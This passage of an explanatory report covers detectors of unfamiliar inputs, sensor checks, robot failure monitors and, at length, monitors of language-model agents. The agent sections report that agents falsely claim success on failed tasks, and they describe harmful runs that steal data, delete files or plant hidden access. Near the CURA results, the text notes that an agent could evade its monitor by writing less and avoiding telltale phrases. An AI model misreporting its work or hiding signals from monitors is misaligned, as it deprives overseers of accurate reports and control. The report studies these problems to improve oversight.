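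The result concerns a guarantee across a whole range of situations, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs may still work well in the one that a hospital actually faces. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, normal and abnormal inputs never overlap, and the class of detectors is rich enough to include practically every way of dividing them. Digital images of a fixed size meet the first condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem is of little practical help. Narrowing the range of situations is more useful. A developer who knows that the likely abnormal inputs are knee scans, blank frames and images from an old scanner can collect examples of each and test the detector on them, although the test result will apply only to inputs of those kinds.

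## Experiments on unfamiliar inputs, faulty sensors and unusual activations

Fang and colleagues proved that no detector can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input, so developers have to find out by experiment which kinds each detector catches. Many of these experiments have used image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object assigns every picture to one of them, even a picture of something else. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that modern models often make such mistakes with high confidence. One of their examples is a foreign material that could trigger allergies turning up on a food-sorting line.

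### Three scores for a single input

For each class, the classifier computes a number called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{e^{\max_k z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Another score, the energy, uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities:

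$$E = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Familiar inputs tend to have strongly negative energies, so a high energy is suspicious. Here are both scores for three invented images and a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| (2.0, 1.8, 1.5) | 0.41 | −2.9 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | −3.0 |

Both scores suggest that the first image is familiar and the second is not, but only the energy suggests that the third is unfamiliar. The third image's logits are all 7 lower than the first image's. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the probabilities are too, but the energy is 7 higher. Energy can therefore flag an image that fits no class well, even if one class is far ahead of the others.

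The Mahalanobis distance uses activations instead of logits. The developer runs the training images through the network and records the activations $h$ in one of its last layers. From these, the developer computes an average $\mu_k$ for each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. The score of a new image is its distance from the nearest class average, measured in units of normal variation:

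$$M = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. An image with activations (2, 2) is at a distance of 2.1, while one with activations (2, −2) is at a distance of 8.9, even though neither value would be unusual by itself.

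All three scores can miss a manipulated image. If the image makes the classifier produce the logits (10, 2, 1), with the largest for the wrong class, its highest probability is 0.9995 and its energy is −10.0, the same as for an ordinary image with those logits. No threshold on either score can separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance may still reveal the manipulation, but only if the activations in the monitored layer are unusual.

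### Images close to the training data and far from it

OpenOOD is a public benchmark for such scores (OOD is short for out-of-distribution). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the test images into near ones, which resemble the training data, and far ones. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplanes and birds. Its near images show other objects, such as bottles and apples, and its far images show digits, textures and scenes.

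Their largest test used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a standard network called ResNet-50. These were some of the AUROCs:

| Score | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH, which removes or rescales some activations before scoring | 0.782 | 0.957 |

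On unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, the Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing, and even ASH incorrectly ranked more than one in five pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images.

The gap between the columns partly comes from how the researchers sorted the images. ImageNet's classes are so varied that the researchers couldn't define "near" by content, so they put the collections on which detectors did worst into the near group. When they did sort by content, the gap sometimes disappeared. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.803 on near images and 0.778 on far ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector will catch inputs that look obviously wrong to a person.

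More recent methods do better, though near images remain difficult. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), for example, presents a detector built on a model that links pictures with text. With ImageNet-1K as the normal data, it reached an AUROC of 0.842 on NINCO, one of the near collections, and 0.967 on Textures, a far one. The detector still made many errors on NINCO. At a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group (either the normal or the unfamiliar images), it misclassified 61% of the other group on NINCO and 18% on Textures.

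Methods that improve results on far images can also worsen them on near ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combined the softmax score with a measure of how close an image's activations are to the class averages. The combination produced large gains on far images, especially textures, but a consistent loss on SSB-hard, the other near collection, which an average over all collections would hide.

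A detector's performance also depends on how developers trained the classifier. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet by different methods, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The type of image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and near images were the hardest to detect. The particular pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%, far more than either explained alone. Several leading detectors performed best or nearly best on the standard version of the network, which their developers had probably used when designing them. Among versions more accurate than the standard one, AUROC tended to fall slightly as accuracy rose. A developer who retrains a classifier to make it more accurate may therefore make an unchanged detector less effective.

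Krumpl and colleagues also found that the softmax score poorly distinguishes unfamiliar images from difficult ones. Its AUROC was 0.907 for unfamiliar images against normal images that the classifier got right, but only 0.677 against normal images that it got wrong. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the activations from many layers, scored 0.897 in both comparisons and ranked second overall. Yet in the 2023 benchmark, GRAM was among the weakest detectors on ImageNet-1K, scoring 0.617 on near images and 0.797 on far ones. The 2026 average includes digits and artificial images that imitate sensor failures, which may explain part of the difference.

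Published rankings are therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that developers first tuned most of these methods on everyday photographs. Its comparison, which includes a benchmark of medical images, uses a new search for settings on each benchmark. A hospital would need to run its own search with its classifier and scans.

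Standard tests measure how well a detector spots new kinds of object. But in real use, familiar objects often look different. They may be blurred, or unlit like the traffic lights that driverless cars met during the San Francisco blackout. A good detector should accept a blurred picture of a dog if the classifier can still recognise the dog. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures to the normal images, all the current methods performed poorly. A detector with this weakness could flag hundreds of harmless scans in the hospital whose new scanner makes every image slightly brighter.

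### Checking a sensor against a prediction

With a physical sensor, the operator can often predict the next reading, because a vehicle cannot jump from one place to another. The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed, makes such a prediction at every step. It computes where the vehicle should be from the previous estimate and a model of its motion. It then takes the new measurement and moves the estimate towards it, moving further when the measurement is more reliable. The difference between the measurement $y_t$ and its predicted value $\hat{y}_t$ is called the innovation. To use it as an anomaly score, the monitor divides it by its normal standard deviation:

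$$r_t = \frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \sigma_{\text{prediction}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{measurement}}^2$$

Suppose a predicted position has a standard deviation of 1.8 m and a satellite fix has one of 2.4 m. Their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 2.4^2} = 3$ m, so a fix 12 m from the predicted position is four standard deviations away, a "four-sigma" alarm.

If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, about one normal fix in 15,800 is that far out. A receiver that delivers five fixes per second would still raise a false alarm roughly every 53 minutes. False alarms could be more frequent in practice, because signals that bounce off buildings make large errors more common than they are in a Gaussian distribution.

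Autopilots therefore shouldn't abandon a flight because of one bad position fix. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes how PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, scales the difference between prediction and measurement so that the limit is 1, and ignores any reading whose scaled difference is above that. If PX4 rejects readings for a prolonged period, it treats this as a sign of spoofing (false satellite signals) or a faulty sensor. Meanwhile the drone has to rely on its other sensors and on predictions that become less accurate with time, so waiting for confirmation uses up some of the lead time.

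The check works best against sudden errors. Suppose a failing receiver's error grows by 0.3 m with every fix. Each fix is close to the prediction, so the filter accepts it and uses it in the next prediction, which drifts as well. After 100 fixes, the estimated position could be almost 30 m wrong without a single alarm. To detect the drift, the operator needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the receiver, such as a camera's view of known landmarks.

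Subtle deliberate spoofing is also difficult to detect, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Trained classifiers show promise against it, but developers lack representative examples of spoofing to train them on, and small drones have little computing power to run them. The classifiers are also hard to validate in real flight, so good results in a simulator or on recorded data are weak evidence of performance in the air. The survey recommends research on drones that compare their observations with one another, and on flight controllers that reduce a drone's autonomy when they detect possible spoofing. Such a fallback could make a fairly unreliable alarm useful, since slowing down for a false alarm does much less harm than a crash.

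### Robots that are about to fail

A robot can fail even when all its sensors work, because its control software can choose bad movements. Many robot arms now run on neural networks that have learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. An arm controlled this way can drop an object on one attempt and place it correctly on the next.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a monitor called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful runs, because a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. They compared several scores. The most consistent one uses a separate network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's outputs, which tends to be larger when an observation is unlike those in the successful runs.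 Another score uses a network that learns, only on successful runs, to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The score is the size of the copying error, which is larger on unfamiliar data.

The threshold changes during the run because a normal score may be higher at some moments than at others, for example when the gripper closes. The researchers set it by conformal prediction, a method that derives limits from past cases without assuming a particular distribution. They first compute the average score at each moment across some successful runs. Then, for each run in a second set of successful runs, they record the largest amount by which the score exceeded that average. They set the threshold above the average by a margin large enough to cover 95% of the runs in the second set. A new successful run that resembles these has at most about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at any point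 during the run.

*SAFE* (2025) monitors vision-language-action models, which are large networks that follow written instructions for many tasks. These models succeed on 80–90% of the tasks they were trained on, but only 30–60% of new ones. Because they can complete many new tasks, a monitor that treated everything unfamiliar as a failure would raise too many false alarms. SAFE therefore learns from both successful and failed runs. It takes the model's activations just before they become movements and uses a small network to turn them into a failure score. Developers only need to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.

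The two projects report different measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Xu and colleagues | *SAFE* |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Successful runs only | Successful and failed runs of known tasks |
| Threshold | Varies over time, with a target of 5% false alarms | Same method, set on known tasks and tested on new ones at various targets |
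| Simulation | Balanced accuracy of about 76% | AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks |
| Real robot | Balanced accuracy of about 74% | AUROC of at most 0.64 on new tasks |
| False alarms | Nearly every successful run, in some changed conditions on the real robot | Above the target on three of five benchmarks |
| Timing | Usually before an average successful run would have ended | Early in the run, and "potentially before the failure happens" |

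The figures from Xu and colleagues are averages of the best score in each setting, and an operator can't know in advance which score that will be. They also correspond to moderate recall, since a balanced accuracy of 76% means a recall of 57% if the false-alarm rate stays at the intended 5%. In one simulated task, the robot succeeded in 98% of runs at moving a can from one bin to another, so with the same recall and false-alarm rate, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

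The false alarms on the real robot came from modest changes. The robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled with a blue spatula next to it, or wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. It still succeeded in 52–76% of these runs. But with a threshold set under the original conditions, most scores flagged most runs, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues respond that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Thresholds set separately for each condition worked better, but an operator must first collect successful runs in the new condition, and by then the warning may no longer be needed.

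The SAFE experiments tested adapted versions of both scores described above. For new tasks on a real robot, the score based on Gaussian noise had an AUROC of 0.52 and the one based on a random network 0.46, no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues had designed the scores for a robot with one task, so this doesn't contradict their results but does limit where they apply. SAFE's own monitor also did much worse on the real robot than in simulation. In some simulations, activations from failed runs gathered in one region regardless of the task, but on the real robot they were mixed with those from successful runs. The SAFE researchers suspect that the 13 real tasks, which ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, were too varied for their failures to have much in common.

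In one of the simulators, differences in run length could have made the test misleading. A successful run ends as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues until time runs out, so a monitor that only counted seconds would have detected every failure. The researchers removed this advantage by scoring all runs of a task at the same elapsed time.

Neither experiment directly measured how much warning these monitors give. Xu and colleagues timed alarms from the start of the run, not relative to the failure. In their examples, the alarm came as a part slipped from the gripper, as two arms dropped a hammer or as a fold went wrong. The SAFE researchers watched recordings and marked when each failure began, but this was sometimes unclear because a robot that freezes may recover. Their examples from the real robot show alarms after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped.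 Nobody intervened during those runs, so the experiment did not test whether an alarm would have given anyone time to prevent a failure. An alarm at the moment of a slip can still be useful if it stops the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper.

Speed also matters. Xu and colleagues tested an older method that compares 256 possible sets of movements at every step, taking 1.45 seconds each time. In nearly all cases, its alarms came after an average successful run would have finished. Their own best score took at most 0.04 seconds per step to compute.

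*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, a later design that aims to reduce false alarms from harmless novelty. It looks for two signs of failure: several unfamiliar observations in a row and high uncertainty about what to do next. A single odd camera frame is weak evidence of trouble because recent robot networks can often cope with a brief or mild disturbance. Like FAIL-Detect, FIPER needs data only from successful runs, and it needs just a few of them. But waiting for several odd observations delays the alarm.

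### Answers that come from a different internal process

Mechanistic anomaly detection reads a model's activations, as SAFE does, but applies to language models, where a failure may not be visible in the output. A model might give a plausible answer for the wrong reasons, for instance by agreeing with the user instead of working out the problem. To detect such cases, the operator first records the model's activations on trusted cases, in which people have checked that it behaves as intended. The monitor then flags any later answer whose activations differ too much from the trusted ones, even if the answer looks normal. The operator does not have to specify in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

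Testing this requires a model with two known ways of producing an answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from a project led by the research group EleutherAI, describes experiments with such models. The researchers trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish the two kinds of answer on hard questions with names that were not in the detectors' training data.

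In an earlier version of the test, every normal question had the name Alice and every quirky one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed just by reacting to the name. The researchers replaced these with 16 names for normal questions and 16 for quirky ones. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, this made detection easier only on modular addition (arithmetic with remainders) and often much harder on other subjects. Much of the earlier success probably came from the names.

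These are AUROCs for some of the subjects, averaged over all the detectors tested:

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some low scores have causes other than poor detection. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, so there was little for a detector to find. It did learn the rules for populations and sentiment. The population questions are flawed, however, because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and "false" for all the hard ones, which made even normal test answers unlike the trusted ones. The clearest failure is on sentiment, where the average detector was close to guessing on both models. The best detectors reached 0.76 on Mistral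 and 0.74 on Llama, but the researchers could identify them only after seeing the results.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. On modular addition, the detectors did well on Mistral (0.878 on average), although that model had hardly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. They may have been responding to the names, or to some other difference between the questions, rather than to faulty reasoning. However, the Mahalanobis distance worked about as well on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer as on questions where they give different answers. A monitor that reads only answers could not have done that. This result is consistent with detecting the reasoning process, but also with recognising names.

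Averaged over all subjects, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. If the scores of Llama's normal and quirky answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 8% of the quirky answers. Detectors improved when they could also learn from unlabelled examples of the new behaviour, and the best average AUROC for Llama rose from 0.762 to 0.791. An operator would have to collect such examples over time, so this improvement would not help catch the first case.

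A second detector added little. Across tests, the scores of different activation-based methods had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, which suggests that they succeed and fail on the same tests. Methods that measure how much each part of the network contributes to the answer were less correlated, at 0.60. Some of them did modestly better than chance where activations gave no useful signal, but simply merging the two kinds of measurement did not improve detection.

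Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and more realistic tests. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model. This would be worrying if it held generally, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and earlier research had found that detection worked better on larger models. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The researchers trained them to follow simple faulty rules, not to deceive, so the results don't indicate how well these methods would detect deliberate deception. They also tried a detector modelled on one that had worked on models trained to deceive. It reached an average AUROC of only 0.642 on Mistral, and they judged it much less effective than in the original setting.

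## Experiments on AI agents: whether alarms come early enough

A company that rents a language model cannot read its activations, but it can watch what an agent does with the model. The agent produces written reasoning, actions and usually a final report. A task may take dozens of steps, which gives a monitor time to gather evidence, but it has to gather enough before the damage is done.

### Agents' reports on their own work

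The simplest monitor would be the agent itself, if it reported its own failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an operator could rely on such reports, using 361 tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark in which an agent operates an Ubuntu desktop. The agent used one language model, qwen3.7-plus, in three roles: a gate that checked whether the task was possible, a planner, and an executor that carried out the plan. It solved 290 tasks completely. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 82.9, compared with 72.4 for people.

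Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success. Six ran out of steps, and the model provider's content filter stopped one. The executor had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Of the 331 claims of success, 267 (81%) were correct, but accuracy fell from 88% for claims made within the first ten steps to 41% for those made after fifty steps.

The agent's instructions explain part of this. The executor's prompt reserved the failure tool for unrecoverable errors and told the executor not to second-guess the gate. The gate let through seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the executor correctly concluded that the task was impossible but deferred to the gate's verdict. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller and much weaker agent, declared failure 142 times on the same 361 tasks, but it also falsely claimed success 118 times. Kumar and colleagues link the difference to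 capability, but the two agents also differ in design, so the comparison can't establish that capability is responsible.

Other experiments found very different rates of false success claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps where a database shows what the agent actually did. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures, and rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, three configurations claimed success on 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. An operator can't assume that the desktop agent's 90% rate, or a low rate found elsewhere, will apply to another system.

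Agents also misreport their actions outside benchmarks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of failed tasks and found 679 cases of such misreporting, 10.3% of the total. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. These complaints don't show how often agents misreport across all tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI release with their models now describe false claims of completion.

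An operator could instead ask an agent how confident it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents built on 15 models rate their confidence after each task. Newer models' ratings matched their average success rates more closely than older models' did. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence matches perfectly, and its ratings don't help find the failures. AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures, generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks. It did not improve noticeably on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

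### Effort, wording and screens

The CURA monitor ignores the agent's verdict on its own work and reads the logs and screenshots that the test software already records. It uses four kinds of evidence:

- effort, measured by the number of steps and of tokens the model writes;
- wording that admits difficulty, such as "not working" or "going in circles", which the monitor finds with 16 fixed text patterns;
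- deviation from successful steps, in how long a step takes, how much the model writes and how much the screen changes;
- screen changes that differ from those a simple model, trained on successful runs, predicts.

The executor often described its trouble while still working, so the wording is informative. At least one of the 16 patterns appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, which explains part of this gap. The monitor also checks whether the executor announces a new approach and then repeats one of its last three actions.

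While the agent works, the monitor converts six of these measurements into standard deviations from their normal values and adds them up, with signs chosen so that a larger sum means more risk. The total $S_t$ for step $t$ then enters a CUSUM, the running total with a reset to zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

CUSUM's proof of optimality doesn't apply here because $S_t$, unlike Page's original score, isn't a log ratio of two known probability densities. The limit on false alarms comes from how the researchers set the threshold. They tested candidate thresholds on successful runs, starting with the highest, and kept lowering the threshold while an exact statistical test showed a false-alarm rate within the budget. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than the budget, as long as future successful runs resemble these. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require examples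 of failed runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect failures.

For a budget of 10%, the threshold was 16.97. If every step scores 2, the total grows by 1.5 per step and the alarm comes at step 12. A run that fails within five steps would need an average step score of almost 4 to trigger the alarm.

### Thirty-one steps of warning

These are the results for CURA and two simpler alarms with thresholds set the same way. One applies a CUSUM to the number of tokens written, and the other goes off when a run reaches a certain length.

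| False-alarm budget | CURA's actual false-alarm rate | Failures CURA caught | Median steps from CURA's alarm to end of run | Failures caught by token count | Failures caught by run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 | 38.0% | 46.5% |

At the 10% budget, CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures (42%) and raised false alarms on 19 of the 290 successes (6.6%). About three in five alarms were therefore correct, but that share would fall if failures were rarer than the one task in five seen here. Kumar and colleagues also repeatedly split the successful runs, using some to set the threshold and the rest to measure false alarms. The false alarm rate then averaged 5.6%, and recall fell slightly, to 41%.

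The median warning of 31 steps covers only the failures that CURA caught. Half of all failed runs had ended by step 23, too early to give 31 steps of warning. The long warnings come from agents that struggled for a long time before failing. A larger budget lowers the threshold, which never delays the alarm in a given run but lets the monitor catch shorter failures as well, so the median warning gets shorter.

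At the model's typical speed in this experiment, 31 steps take roughly four minutes. That is enough time for an automatic supervisor, or a person who is already watching, to respond, but far too little for the four-hour investigations that respondents described in the Abnormal AI survey.

The simpler alarms did surprisingly well. An alarm that goes off at step 40 of every run, and uses no other information about the agent, caught 24 of the 71 failures at the 10% budget. After the runs had ended, the total number of tokens separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.802. CURA's combined score reached 0.828, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reason to use the more complicated monitor is that it caught more failures during the run, six more than either simple alarm at the 10% budget and ten more than the better one at 20%. Because these results come from a single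 agent and 71 failures, an operator might reasonably begin with a step limit.

Some warning was available before the agent began the task. The gate correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and wrongly refused none. Measures of effort during the check, such as the time taken and the amount written, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69. The AUROC rose to 0.74 once the plan existed and to 0.81 after 15 steps of execution.

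### What happened when someone acted on the alarms

Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks in two ways. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, replaced the planner on every task from the start. In the second, the original agent worked alone until CURA raised an alarm at the 20% budget. Claude Opus 5 then inspected the run and either wrote a short correction or made the agent plan again, at most twice per task.

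Each method recovered 23 tasks, but the alarms triggered the stronger model in only 38 of the 70 runs. They also led to six recoveries that a better plan at the start had not achieved. However, some of the 23 recoveries would have happened anyway, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. The researchers estimate that luck could account for 13 changed outcomes in each set. They did not run a comparison in which the supervisor steps in at random moments, which would isolate the value of the alarm's timing.

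The same threshold also raised false alarms, flagging 46 of the tasks that the agent had originally solved. When the researchers reran these with the supervisor available, eight failed, two of them without any intervention. The net gain across all 361 tasks was therefore 15 (23 minus 8), which raised the share solved from 80.3% to 84.5%.

Stopping the agent at each alarm was worse. At a threshold with 10% false alarms, stopping saved 28% of the tokens but cut the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, because it ended runs that would have succeeded and did not repair failing ones. An alarm's usefulness depends heavily on the response the operator has prepared.

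### Quick and quiet failures

Recall varied widely between applications. At the 10% budget, CURA caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. The groups are small, but the missed runs share a pattern in which the agent finishes quickly, repeats little and confidently claims success.

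In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the style the user wanted. The result would have scored 0.29, while the same executor scored 0.99 when the plan had the right content. Nothing in the executor's behaviour distinguished the two runs, so no threshold on behaviour could have separated them.

Several other common signals also failed. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words added no information beyond the length of the run, and a language model that judged single screenshots had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than chance. CURA's signals could not reliably distinguish failures that a better plan would fix from other failures, so an alarm does little to help the supervisor choose a remedy.

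Changing the agent also makes the monitor less reliable. With the stronger planner, CURA's AUROC fell to 0.717 and its false-alarm rate tripled, so an operator would have to reset the threshold after such an upgrade. On UI-TARS, which tends to fail by repeating itself, combining length, step and screen measurements did slightly worse than using length alone.

All these failures were unintentional. An agent that tried to evade the monitor could write less, avoid the telltale phrases and finish early. Kumar and colleagues therefore make no claim about such agents, and they advise developers never to train an agent against its monitor, because the agent would learn to hide the signals.

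### When the first harmful step is known

CURA's researchers did not know when a run went wrong, only when it ended. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 9,429 runs by coding agents, with a label on the first harmful step of each harmful run. The harms include stealing data, destroying files and installing hidden access for later use. Language models wrote the runs from 127 incident patterns, which the researchers drew from their own observations of deployed agents and from public databases of attacks and AI failures.

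Let $s_r$ be the first harmful step and $s_d$ the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm. The Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the alarm comes at the harmful step or within the next $k$ steps, with $k$ normally 3:

$$\mathrm{EIR}_k = \frac{\text{number of detected harmful runs with } s_r \le s_d \le s_r + k}{\text{number of detected harmful runs}}$$

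An alarm before $s_r$ earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. Only the first alarm in each run counts. The rate excludes undetected runs, so a monitor that catches one harmful run in a hundred can still score 1.0. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all harmful runs that the monitor catches early.

Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 harmful and 108 clean runs, built from incident patterns that they had not used during development:

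| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Early Intervention Rate | Average position of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 5.0 steps before harm |
| 23 kinds of constraint, such as permitted network addresses | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 5.3 steps before harm |
| Language model as judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 0.4 steps before harm |
| Text patterns, with uncertain steps passed to the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 2.7 steps before harm |

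The text patterns caught 86% of harmful runs, but only 23% of those detections fell inside the window. The researchers calculate that an alarm at a random step would do about as well, at 24%. The timing is poor because the patterns match pieces of code that also appear in legitimate work. For example, a pattern for commands that download files would match an ordinary software installation at step 3 and use up the first alarm long before the agent stole anything at step 9. The run still counts as detected, so recall is high despite the poor timing. The same problem shows in the 77.8% false-alarm rate on clean runs.

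The random baseline may be too low. The window covers up to four steps, and runs in the main collection average 12.7 steps, so a random step should land in the window closer to a third of the time than a quarter. A higher baseline would make the text patterns look worse than random, so the criticism of them would still hold.

### How far the result extends to other pattern-based monitors

Felicia and colleagues conclude that their result makes all deployed pattern-based monitors unsuitable for real-time oversight, but they tested only one set of 847 patterns, compiled from general security sources, and only on coding agents. A company that blocks a single forbidden command, such as deleting its production database, also uses a pattern, and that pattern would match at the moment of harm. A test of a broad set meant to recognise every kind of misconduct is weak evidence about such a narrow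 rule.

The runs are also synthetic. The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude 3, both old models by 2026, to write runs of a given length in which the agent misbehaves at a given step. A real agent might drift into harm gradually, or give more plausible reasons for it. Four of the researchers checked the labels themselves. They reviewed every run according to the paper's main text, but only the runs flagged by automatic checks and a fifth of the rest according to its appendix.

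The results also change a great deal with the test set. For several additional experiments, the researchers used a larger set of 639 harmful and 639 clean runs:

| | Held-out set (108 harmful runs) | Larger set (639 harmful runs) |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of text patterns | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| False-alarm rate of judge | 5.6% | 36.4% |
| Early Intervention Rate of text patterns | 0.23 | 0.26 |
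| Early Intervention Rate of judge | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Recall of judge | 95% | 62% |

On the larger set, the judge still has an advantage in timing, though a smaller one, but it now raises more false alarms than the text patterns instead of fewer. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in this set came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made those runs artificially easy for the patterns. The held-out set is therefore a better test of the patterns, but the shared templates don't explain why the judge raised false alarms on more than a third of the clean runs in the larger set. An operator's ordinary work could resemble the clean runs in either set.

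The experiment shows that a monitor can have high recall even when its alarms carry almost no information about when the harm occurs. Buyers therefore need to know at which step a monitor's alarms came, as well as its recall.

### One alarm, two verdicts

The Early Intervention Rate and CURA's count of remaining steps can give opposite results for the same alarm. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space on a server. At step 8 it is repeating commands that have already failed, at step 12 it deletes the only backup, and at step 20 it finishes and claims success. The table shows how an alarm at each of four steps would score on each measure.

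| First alarm | By CURA's measure | By StepShield's measure | Steps before the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | Success, with 12 steps of warning | No credit, since nothing harmful has happened | 4 |
| Step 12 | Success, with 8 steps of warning | Early | 0 |
| Step 14 | Success, with 6 steps of warning | Early | −2 |
| Step 18 | Success, with 2 steps of warning | Detected, but too late | −6 |

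Only the alarm at step 8 gives someone time to intervene before the agent deletes the backup. CURA's measure counts this alarm as a success, while StepShield's counts it as a false alarm. Both measures count the alarm at step 14 as a success, although it comes after the backup has been deleted.

Each definition suits the failures its researchers studied. Most of CURA's failures are unfinished or botched tasks, and much of the harm comes afterwards, when a user relies on a false claim of success, so it makes sense to count steps to the end of the run. Under StepShield's definition, a monitor gets no credit for an alarm unrelated to the harm. In the example, the alarm at step 8 deserves credit only if the monitor reacted to the repeated failures rather than just matching the word "disk". The alarm's position doesn't show which of these happened, so the operator also needs to know how often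 the monitor reacts the same way to agents that go on to finish the job properly.

For irreversible actions, the three-step allowance is too generous. StepShield's monitors examine each action before the agent carries it out, so an alarm at step 12 could still save the backup if the system held the action until someone decided whether to allow it, but an alarm at step 13 would be too late. On the larger set, the judge's rate fell from 0.59 with a three-step window to 0.34 with a one-step window, so many of the alarms counted as early came two or three steps after the harm had begun.

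### Whole workflows as graphs

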